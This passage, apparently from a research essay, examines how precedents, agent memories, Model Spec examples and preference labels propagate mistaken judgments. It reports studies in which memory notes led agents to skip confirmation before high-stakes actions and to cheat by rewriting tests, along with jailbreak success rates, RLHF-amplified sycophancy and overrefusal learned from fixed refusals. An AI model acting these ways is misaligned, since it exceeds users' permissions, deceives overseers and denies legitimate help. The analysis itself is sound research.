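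Chen and Zhang compared judges given precedents with judges given only written guidelines. In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for the language model. Neither gain was statistically significant in the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask who is at fault in a personal dispute. The samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus, which had the largest gain, came from a single batch of ten comments.

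After reading the cases, the people in the experiment also gave their own verdicts, without being bound by the precedents they had selected. In the same four groups, these verdicts were not statistically significantly more accurate than those of people who had only the guidelines. The gains appeared only when the precedents were binding. It seems people could tell which old cases were relevant but didn't give them enough weight when deciding for themselves.

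The result was reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where people who could depart from the precedents beat the guidelines by 20 points and binding precedents gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum may differ because its moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguity. They could not run the same comparison for the language model because the whole set of precedents was too long for it to read at once.

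These results measure how well a system reproduces a group's past practice, not whether that practice was good. Reproducing it is a reasonable goal for a forum that wants consistent moderation. But if moderators had wrongly removed a certain kind of comment for a year, a system that kept removing it would score as accurate. Chen and Zhang openly assume that past judgments are reliable, borrowing the idea from *stare decisis*, the courts' practice of standing by earlier decisions. Binding precedent helps because it keeps judges from substituting their own views for the group's, but it also restrains a judge who correctly sees that the old verdict was a mistake.

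The number of retrieved cases also matters. Accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three cases, and it leveled off at three to ten, depending on the group. A single bad precedent decides the outcome if it is the only case retrieved, but in a set of 15 the other cases can outweigh it. Larger sets were also more likely to contain at least one case with the right verdict, which a careful judge could choose.

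### Agents that learn from their own work

People supply the verdicts in a case repository, but many AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, build up a memory on their own. An agent saves a record of each finished task and retrieves similar records when it gets a new one, so its earlier answers become precedents for later ones.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens to mistakes in such a system, using three agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, AgentDriver plans the next few seconds of a self-driving car's path, and the third agent identifies attacks on a computer network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four similar records for each task.

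The researchers compared four policies. The agent could add nothing to its starting records, store every finished task, store only the tasks that a language model approved, or store only those whose results matched the known right answer. The last policy stands in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
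| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

EHRAgent did worse with about 2,400 unfiltered records than with the 100 it started with. Strict selection more than doubled its accuracy but hardly helped the network agent. AgentDriver did worse when a language model approved which new records to store than when it stored no new ones.

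Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, even when the old output was wrong. Correct records therefore help with similar tasks, while incorrect ones lead the agent to repeat their errors.

To measure how much the errors in memory hurt performance, they ran AgentDriver again with the same retrieved records but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The original agent did worse than the version with corrected paths from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval, since each mistaken path could lead to more mistaken paths that were also stored. Under strict selection, the agent started behind but overtook the corrected version after roughly 2,000 tasks.

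When the researchers added random errors to the starting records and stored nothing new, performance still fell sharply within 500 tasks, even though the errors could not multiply. Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles starting with a faulty set of cases.

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved lately. Another deletes a record after the agent has used it about five times, if the tasks that relied on it went badly on average. Combined with strict selection, the second rule raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent and the network agent's from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. Both rules together gave EHRAgent about the same accuracy, 42.9 percent, with 248 records instead of 1,012.

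The rules did much worse when a language model decided which tasks had gone well. Deleting records by their results then lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent and AgentDriver's from 37.0 to 34.0 percent, probably because the model misjudged some tasks and discarded good records.

Cases about how a chatbot should behave are more like this second situation, since they have no answer key. A reviewer who holds the same mistaken standard that led to a bad verdict would keep the verdict, approve later answers that conform to it, and perhaps delete the exceptions.

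### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, but Xiong and colleagues found the same trend in AgentDriver with two stronger models of the time, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In 2026, researchers reported related problems in much newer models.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stored lessons from its past runs. They collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the failed runs with the successful ones and traced 52 percent of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, in 41 it was valid but did not fit the task, in 45 the agent misused a valid item, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. The other 171 failures had no clear link to memory, which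 is unsurprising because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. All five memory systems they tested raised the agent's average score, so a developer who looked only at averages could miss these failures.

An agent can also keep general rules it infers from its records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule could return after being deleted. The agent follows the rule, stores a record of what it did, and later infers the same rule from that record. They call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a statistical association between older and newer rules, which does not show that one caused the other.

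In a more direct comparison, they had the agent write guidance for each task and then either store it or throw it away. Throwing it away improved the success rate in all four settings, by 12.3 and 28.0 points for the weaker model, Llama-4-Scout, but by only 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Stronger models may therefore be harmed less by their own bad rules.

An agent may not recognize a wrong item in its memory as the source of a problem. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that planted wrong values in an agent's memory of a conversation. At the end, 80 percent of them were still there, and they had raised the failure rate by 43 points. The agent quoted the altered record in 97 percent of its wrong answers. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly blamed the step that produced the answer, because the record it had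 cited did support that answer. The test covered only 20 scenes and one model. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) also finds that errors can persist over several turns of a conversation, mostly because the system writes them into its memory.

Most of this research measures whether an agent gets a task right, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to the question of how an AI should behave. It compares agents whose memories contain only refusals of harmful requests, only completed tasks, or both. Agents with only refusals in memory were the hardest to trick into doing harm, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks. Stored completions made agents less safe, and a mixture partly balanced safety and helpfulness. This pattern held for every model in the study. Stored refusals thus had a similar effect to the 2022 preference labels, without any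 training.

### Can distinguishing contain a bad precedent?

Courts limit the reach of a bad precedent by distinguishing it. Whether AI systems can do the same depends on how well they can tell which differences between cases matter.

Caputo thinks cases have an advantage over abstract principles here. If a developer tells a model to be just, the model relies on whatever sense of the word it picked up in training. If the developer gives it a set of just decisions, the model can look for the pattern in them, and the people who chose the cases will have a better idea of what it will find. When Caputo wrote this, nobody had used the case-repository approach to train a model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) has since described a method for training models on cases as well as rules.

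Caputo's main objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Any two cases have infinitely many similarities and differences, so a judge reasoning by analogy needs some theory of which similarities are relevant, and that theory cannot come from the cases themselves. Sunstein's example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld a Virginia law on forced sterilization partly by analogy with compulsory vaccination. On Sunstein's account, Holmes was really reasoning from a principle about the public welfare so general that vaccination and sterilization can look alike under it, and he did not test it against narrower principles.

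A case repository also lacks a stated principle for extending its verdicts to new situations, although the experts' dimensions show which facts to vary. Caputo proposes replacing the experts at this stage with public deliberation. People would agree on principles, a language model would generate borderline applications of them, and people would judge those applications and could explain their verdicts in writing. There should also be public oversight of the kinds of analogy that models draw.

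The written explanations look like the most useful part of this proposal because they would record which facts a verdict depended on. Letting the public choose instead of experts would not remove the problem, since any dimension that nobody in the public process mentions would still be missing. Caputo discloses having begun work with the researchers who developed the approach.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, takes a more formal approach. It counts a difference between a new case and a precedent as significant if one side can emphasize it and the other side cannot play it down. To decide which differences are significant, the model is given a hierarchy showing how the facts relate to the broader issues in the dispute. In a real repository, someone would have to write that hierarchy, or the model would have to guess it.

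When models guess, they often treat unlike cases as alike. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then gave it the note at the start of a new session with a far more serious task, such as changing where a large payment goes. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

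Without the notes, the agents skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1 percent of runs. With them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent. The user's original instruction was reasonable, but the agents broadened it when they wrote it down, and 93 percent of 599 notes went beyond what the user had said. For example, "No need to check with me" during a clean-up became a general rule against asking for confirmation.

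In another experiment, agents rightly updated outdated software tests to match correct code. Their notes then led them to rewrite correct tests that had caught a real security flaw. On a benchmark that gives agents a chance to cheat by changing tests, notes from ten such sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent. The rate for Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, hardly changed. The tasks were all simulated, and the notes recorded users' wishes and the agents' working habits rather than a developer's verdicts. But notes and stored verdicts both depend on the model to recognize when an old decision no longer applies.

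Keeping the original facts helps somewhat. When Liang and colleagues gave the agents the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, unsafe actions were usually less common, but still far more common than without memory. On tasks where the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions, one of which was harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 percent of the time whether it had the transcript or the note.

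Models can also give too much weight to a difference between cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates a precedent's facts from its recorded outcome. In one experiment, the model approved 55.1 percent of requests without any precedents. The rate fell to 44.1 percent when the model read similar cases correctly marked as approved, and to 28.7 percent when it read cases correctly marked as denied.

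As expected, the recorded outcomes made the model more likely to reach the same outcome, but the facts of those cases had the opposite effect. The approved cases had features that the new request lacked, so the request looked weak by comparison, even if the rules did not make those features decisive. This suggests that a wrongful denial does more harm than a justified one, because both its verdict and its favorable facts count against the next applicant.

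Even perfect distinguishing only confines a bad precedent to the cases that really resemble it, and in those cases a judge who follows the rules has to repeat the mistake. In the graduate-school cases before *Brown*, the students won but "separate but equal" survived. A judge could escape a bad precedent by exaggerating a small difference. That might produce the right answer once, but it leaves the wrong verdict in the repository and adds a misleading distinction.

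In *Case Law Grounding*, if the judge decides that none of the 15 retrieved cases applies, the system treats this as a tie among all of them and adopts the verdict of the case most similar to the request in wording and meaning. A developer could easily change this by sending such requests to a person, who could then set a new precedent.

Another remedy is to let the model check where a stored lesson came from. Lee and colleagues built a memory system called WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the run that produced it. They prompt the agent to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. On tasks that the agent could usually solve without memory, it failed 4.5 percent of the time with the links and 6.5 percent with the same lessons but no links. Failures that the researchers traced to wrong or ill-fitting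 lessons fell from 26 without the links to 13 with them.

Following the link from a stored lesson to its original record can expose an error when the lesson misrepresents that record. In one household simulation, a stored rule was that a task was complete once an object sat beside a lit lamp, but the record of the original run contradicted it. The same check may not catch a developer's mistaken verdict. If a reviewer in 2022 considered a request carefully, wrongly decided that the model should refuse, and recorded the decision accurately, an agent that followed the link would find a record that fully supported the refusal.

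## How much do the worked examples in a model specification fix?

An agent with a memory can sometimes follow a link from a stored lesson to the record behind it, but a chatbot usually has no link back to the worked examples in its developer's specification, which influence it mainly through training. A mistaken example does harm only to the extent that the model learns it, though the model may also learn something broader than the example's author decided.

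OpenAI's Model Spec is useful to study because OpenAI published at least eight dated versions between May 2024 and October 2026 and gave reasons for some of the changes.

### What the examples are for

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the prompt in a worked example is often hard and close to an important boundary between what the model should and shouldn't do. The exchange should make one distinction clear and show the tone OpenAI wants, which is difficult to describe in prose, but it doesn't have to resemble a real conversation. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and relies on larger sets of test prompts to cover unusual situations.

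How much an example fixes depends partly on the section it illustrates. In the October 2025 version of its model specification, OpenAI (2025) gave every section a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override root rules. Guidelines have the lowest authority, and users can override them implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A user who notices a wrong example under a guideline can therefore ask for something else, but only OpenAI can correct one under a root rule.

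OpenAI also intends models to extend specific instructions and examples to situations they don't mention. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version, described the spec's default behaviors as a "template for handling conflicts". The October 2025 version kept that phrase and explained that the relative importance of different goals is otherwise hard to put into words.

OpenAI's comparison with the law rests on the same idea. A written constitution cannot anticipate every case, so governments also need clarifications and explicit rulings. Published rules also restrain the people who write them, who have to change the rules openly. But OpenAI writes both the principles and the rulings, and the previous version of its specification does not bind it. It also gives little reasoning for its rulings, at most a short label for what is wrong with the bad reply.

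The Spec covers a horizon of zero to three months, which includes only what OpenAI's models already do or what the company has concrete plans to train. OpenAI says the Spec's main readers are people. The document describes the behavior OpenAI wants but leaves out most of the training that produces it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an example went directly into the training data, guided the staff who prepared that data, or only helped settle an argument in a meeting.

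### One example, and what a model could learn from it

The March 2026 account reproduces an example from a section called "Assume best intentions", a principle OpenAI has included since 2024. A user asks for help with a business plan for a new tobacco company. The compliant reply mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then gives a structured plan. The violating reply says ethical concerns must be dealt with before the business model and lists some ethical questions. OpenAI labels the violation "needing to ethically justify starting a tobacco company".

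The example settles that a person who wants help with a lawful but harmful business doesn't have to defend it first. OpenAI says the example illustrates intellectual freedom and being non-judgmental. Plenty of people would disagree with this choice because tobacco kills many of its users, so the example decides a contested case.

The two replies differ in other ways too. The part of the compliant reply that OpenAI prints doesn't mention health or include the plan itself. Only the violating reply asks the user questions. A model trained on the pair could pick up on any of these differences.

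Suppose a user now asks for a business plan for a betting app that sends special offers to people who have just lost money. The example's authors may never have thought about such a request. Several lessons fit the tobacco pair equally well, and they lead to different replies:

| Lesson the model draws from the tobacco pair | Its reply about the betting app |
|---|---|
| People don't have to justify a lawful business | Writes the plan, and may warn that the offers target compulsive gamblers |
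| Ethics has no place in business advice | Writes the plan and leaves out the harm to gamblers |
| Asking about a user's plans is judgmental | Writes the plan without asking which country the app is for, though the offers may be illegal there |
| Tobacco companies are acceptable | Relies on whatever it learned elsewhere about gambling |

A human reader would probably choose the first lesson, because OpenAI's label identifies what was wrong with the bad reply. But if a developer trains only on the two replies, without the label, nothing in the pair rules out the other lessons.

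OpenAI fills some of these gaps by adding examples. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 it extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. The new examples show the model acknowledging a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. Before that, a model talking to a deluded user would have had to extrapolate from the self-harm examples and from general advice about warmth and honesty, which can conflict.

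Under the October 2025 version, the model could also set aside an instruction that it suspected was mistaken. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the October 2026 version, describes a new section under which the model should accept correction but flag any disagreement. The model would then be in a similar position to the Kansas court in *Brown*, which followed *Plessy* under protest. But the court had formed its own view of the evidence, whereas a model that has learned a mistaken verdict in training may agree with it and have nothing to flag.

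### Easy examples and hard ones

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 version is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", and so don't teach the model or a human reader what to do in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined if several reasons would each be enough to justify it. For example, if a user asks for a poison recipe to use on a neighbor, refusing is clearly right, but the example doesn't show whether the recipe or the threat was decisive. It therefore doesn't help the model decide how to respond to a novelist who wants the recipe or an angry user who only wants to write a letter.

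OpenAI, by contrast, says it wants examples with hard prompts near the boundary. The two positions may be compatible if OpenAI fell short of its aim, and a new section may need a few obvious examples before it can have subtle ones.

The choice of examples affects how much damage a mistake can do. Suppose requests have a risk score from 0 to 10, and the right policy is to help below 6 and refuse above it. If one example shows the model helping at 2 and another shows it refusing at 9, both are correct, but the model could draw its line anywhere between 2 and 9. Correct examples at 5 and 7 would narrow that range to between 5 and 7. But if the developer wrongly marks a refusal at 4 as the right reply, a model that fits that example must draw its line at 4 or lower, and it will wrongly refuse everything between 4 and 6.

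An example that refused at 1 would be even further from the right policy, but a reviewer would probably notice. Examples near the boundary are informative, but people disagree most about those requests, so the examples are also more likely to be wrong without anyone noticing. Easy examples carry less of that risk, but they leave the hard cases to the model's other training, including any mistakes in it.

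### Rules of action or a description of character

Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October 2026 revision, if anything, widened the difference. A model that follows a description of character has to work out for itself what an honest and considerate adviser would tell the tobacco entrepreneur.

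This probably reduces the harm a single mistaken verdict can do, because there are fewer verdicts to copy. A mistake in the description of character could affect many more subjects, though, and would be harder for a critic to trace. A user who gets a strange answer about tobacco can point to OpenAI's example and dispute it, and OpenAI gives allowing this as one of its purposes for publishing the Spec.

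OpenAI has also argued that models will still need detailed guidance as they become more intelligent. Intelligence can often replace rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it is not enough to determine which trade-off a model should make when people disagree about values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no written rules about refusals to debate.

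Even so, OpenAI now asks its models to use more judgment. Its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company wants models to judge well in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The Spec is now organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people to choose and act for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

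### What training on cases does to a model

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* provides some evidence that cases change a model's behavior. It starts from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and examines whether training on long lists of rules works better than training on short rules with illustrative cases.

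The researchers used requests from a public dataset in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime. GPT-4o sorted the requests and filtered out poor training answers, which left 500 examples. The researchers then trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B, in three ways. In the first, the target answer to every request was the same one-sentence refusal. In the second, the target answer included reasoning based on detailed rules for the request's category. In the third, the reasoning drew on a short rule, such as to reflect on social norms and the law, together with relevant cases.

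The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after an attacker disguised them. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The PAP attack, in the form used here, misrepresents the purpose of the request.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
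| Fixed refusal | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Short rule with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

The short rule with cases beat the detailed rules in all four columns, by 1.3 to 8.7 points. It also produced more helpful answers to harmless requests that only sound dangerous, although the models were still somewhat less helpful than they were without safety training. The researchers think that long rule lists encourage a model to match words. For example, a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company may look like a request for violence.

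The rules became shorter when the cases were added, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the cases. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, and a stronger model might handle long rules better.

Showing a model the text without training on it gave mixed results. The detailed rules raised the success rate of the PAIR attack on Llama-3-8B from 44 to 78 percent, and the short rule with cases raised it to 72 percent. For Deepthought-8B, which reasons before it answers, the rate fell from 84 percent to 56 percent with the detailed rules and 48 percent with the short rule and cases. The short rule with cases worked better than the detailed rules for both models, but Llama resisted the attack best with neither.

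The fixed refusals may be the most relevant part of the study for lock-in. They gave the best protection in three of the four columns, but the models also started refusing harmless requests indiscriminately. The 500 training requests all came from hazardous categories, so most of the refusals were presumably right, yet the models learned to refuse far more than the examples justified. A developer who checked the examples one at a time might approve nearly all of them and miss the problem.

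The study did not deliberately test mistaken cases. The researchers noticed some flawed answers in their case-based training data, including refusals without reasoning and reasoning that ended in help with a harmful request, but they didn't measure how those answers affected the model. They then devised a method that uses reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning, and report that it reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. The method treats every listed request as unsafe when it rewards the model. One of their examples is a request for a link to a free copy of a commercial video game. If someone listed a harmless request by mistake, the training would reward the model for refusing it.

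A fairly simple way to test the effect of a mistaken example would be to train two copies of a model on the same specification, with the verdict in one example reversed for one copy. The developer could then compare their answers to requests that resemble the example less and less. The point at which the answers start to agree would show how far the wrong verdict spreads. Restoring the right verdict and continuing the training would then show how easily the mistake can be corrected.

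### Rules that OpenAI later changed

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' specifications, quotes a since-abandoned rule from a 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec. Under this rule, a refusal should typically be one sentence, with a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't comply, such as "I can't help with that", and should never be preachy. There were exceptions for some risky situations. In 2022, Anthropic had called much the same reply evasive and started training its models to explain their refusals instead.

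In September 2025 OpenAI replaced this style with "safe completion," in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. The company said the change should make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

Before that change, a model could do well on the refusal rule by being curt. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models other than OpenAI's did badly on it. Claude models often failed because their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental. OpenAI's later standard still allows criticism of such commentary, but it no longer treats a bare one-sentence refusal as ideal, so a curt reply that passed in spring could fall short in autumn.

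OpenAI rejected this judgment and rewrote the rule, so the judgment was not locked into the written specification. But a model that has learned the old rule keeps it until someone retrains it, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the specification.

OpenAI dropped another instruction because its models no longer needed it. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. In August 2026 OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which probably included this instruction. Leaving it in would have done little harm because the models already behaved that way, but an outdated judgment is more of a problem when it holds a better model back.

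Revision can also remove good judgments. Earlier versions had whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that the October 2026 version mostly drops them as style guidance, although loving humanity is hardly a matter of style. OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects, introduced in September 2025, from the root level to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this too, but reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference. Because OpenAI can rewrite the specification every few months, bad judgments are less likely to become locked in, but good ones can be removed just as easily.

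### Do models follow the specification?

A worked example can't lock in a judgment if models don't follow it. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure the gap from outside. They tested 16 models from six companies on 46 statements from OpenAI's Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution, and 23 from Google's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to probe each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. AI judges then decided whether each reply complied.

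Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64 percent. The paper gives two figures for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules, 79 percent in the introduction and 74 percent in the results. Newer models did not always follow the rules more closely. GPT-4o did better on OpenAI's rules than its successor GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on Anthropic's than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad replies.

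Some apparent failures came from the wording of the rules. Ahmed and colleagues think OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm was badly specified, so judges marked replies as violations even when they fit the spirit of the statement. A model trained with such judges would learn the flaws in the wording along with the statement's intent.

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It uses 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. A model that follows the Spec writes only one. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passed if its median grade was at least 6.

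| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe attribute most of the improvement to better alignment and a small part to testing older models against newer rules. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 prompts, which could easily be chance. The prompts were everyday, text-only situations, none designed to trick the model, and there were fewer than three per clause. That is enough to see whether models broadly follow the Spec, but not how far a particular example has shaped them.

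Compliance also doesn't prove that the document caused the behavior. In the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Spec more closely overall than OpenAI's models did. The companies want many of the same behaviors, and a model can pick up politeness or honesty from other training. The best evidence of a rule's influence would be a behavior that only one developer asks for. The one-sentence refusal comes close, since OpenAI's models used it and most others did not.

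Both tests use the specification as the answer key. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judges positive and negative examples of each statement, and OpenAI gave its grader the Spec itself. OpenAI's researchers also checked the grading instructions against human verdicts, but those people judged whether a reply complied with the Spec, not whether the Spec was right. If a worked example is mistaken, a model that copies it will score better than one that doesn't. So the tests can show a developer that a mistake has spread only if someone already knows it is a mistake.

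Other parts of training can also push a model away from its specification. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, even though the Spec already discouraged this. OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

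## What do accumulated human and AI feedback labels carry forward?

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is a loose preference label that the developer can train on. Crowdworkers who compare pairs of replies produce more careful labels. Nobody looks up an individual label again, so an early mistake can go unnoticed. Its effect on the finished system depends largely on whether other labels repeat or contradict it.

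### From one label to a trained system

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink beer after taking a sleeping pill. Reply A explains that the combination can be dangerous and advises against it. Reply B is "I can't help with medical questions." A worker told to pick the less harmful reply chooses B, because a refusal contains nothing that could hurt anyone.

Preference datasets record very little about that decision. They typically contain the prompt, the two replies and the choice, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Many include a timestamp and some identify the worker, but they usually omit the worker's hours, breaks and earlier tasks. They also omit the worker's reason unless the developer asks for it.

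The reward model then trains on the record using the Bradley-Terry model, the formula from the first section that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choice more probable, with a push proportional to the probability the model had given the opposite choice. Suppose the recorded choice is B. If the model already gave B a 95 percent chance of winning, the new label changes little. If it gave B only 10 percent, the push is 18 times as strong. A surprising label has more effect than an expected one, whether the worker made a mistake or noticed something everyone else had missed.

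The same weights score every other reply, so the label affects those scores too. The reward model may now give slightly higher scores to refusals of questions about cough medicine, or to short replies in general. The developer uses those scores to train the AI system on prompts that no worker saw. After that, the developer could delete the label and even the reward model without changing how the system behaves. Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). That system also keeps no record of the label.

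### Slips and wrong standards in numbers

Suppose that judges who apply the right standard would prefer A to B 90 percent of the time. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the lead that A's score should have:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

This quantity is called the log-odds. Suppose workers randomly record the wrong choice 30 percent of the time. A wins a comparison if the worker prefers A and records it correctly (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63), or prefers B and records it wrongly (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). The learned preference for A is therefore 66 percent, and A's lead falls to ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66, but the reward model still ranks A first. The majority would favor B about 13 percent of the time with 11 such labels, and less than 0.1 percent of the time with 101.

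If the guideline is wrong about this kind of question, careful workers choose B 90 percent of the time. The learned preference for A is then 10 percent and A's lead is −2.20, so B ranks above A. Careless workers would make the error smaller. If they flipped 30 percent of these labels, A would win 34 percent of the time and B's lead would shrink from 2.20 to 0.66.

The next stage of training can magnify the difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use an idealized description in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × its score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes the system toward high scores. Suppose the system gives reply A 90 percent of the time and reply B 10 percent of the time before this stage:

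| Labels | Learned preference for A | A's lead | Share of B replies at β = 1 | Share of B replies at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right standard, no slips | 90% | 2.20 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Right standard, 30% flipped | 66% | 0.66 | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Wrong guideline | 10% | −2.20 | 50% | 90% |

Stronger training partly makes up for slips, since B becomes rarer as β rises. Under the wrong guideline, B goes from one reply in ten to 90 percent of replies at β = 2. That increase depends heavily on how often the system gave B before training. If it had given B only once in a thousand replies, the share at β = 2 would be 7.5 percent.

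Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training makes such agreement more common when agreeing replies are overrepresented among high-scoring replies, and that biased labels can create this condition. In their experiments, reward models often favored agreement, and this shifted behavior in every setup they tried. Even a mild preference for agreement among labelers can be enough, because training acts on the difference in scores and pushes further as β rises.

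Labelers can share an error even when no written guideline causes it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers under sustained stress, perhaps from long hours of labeling disturbing content, may start to prefer different replies. Averaging more labels would reduce this effect if each worker's mood varied around a stable judgment, but not if the same conditions pushed most workers in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of strain concerns content moderation, not the ranking of replies.

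Researchers often test how well training methods handle bad labels by adding random errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the winning and losing replies in a random 5 to 30 percent of pairs, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also flips labels at random. A wrong guideline would instead reverse nearly all the labels on one kind of question and leave the rest unchanged, so a method could do well on these tests and still learn the guideline's mistake.

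### How many labels are wrong?

Estimates of label error range from about 1 percent to 60 percent, mostly because researchers mean different things by "wrong".

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checked five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags an item when a statistical model's predictions suggest a different label from the recorded one. The highest rates came from HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and SHP, which is based on votes for Reddit comments. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, took another approach. They had an independent reward model score both replies in each pair and counted how often the recorded winner got the higher score. The two studies overlap on two datasets:

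| Dataset | What the labels record | Flagged by Cleanlab | Reward model disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings that include how severe the harm in a reply is | 1.4% | not tested |
| HelpSteer | People's ratings of each reply | 3.6% | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores for each reply | 6.1% | 20–30% |
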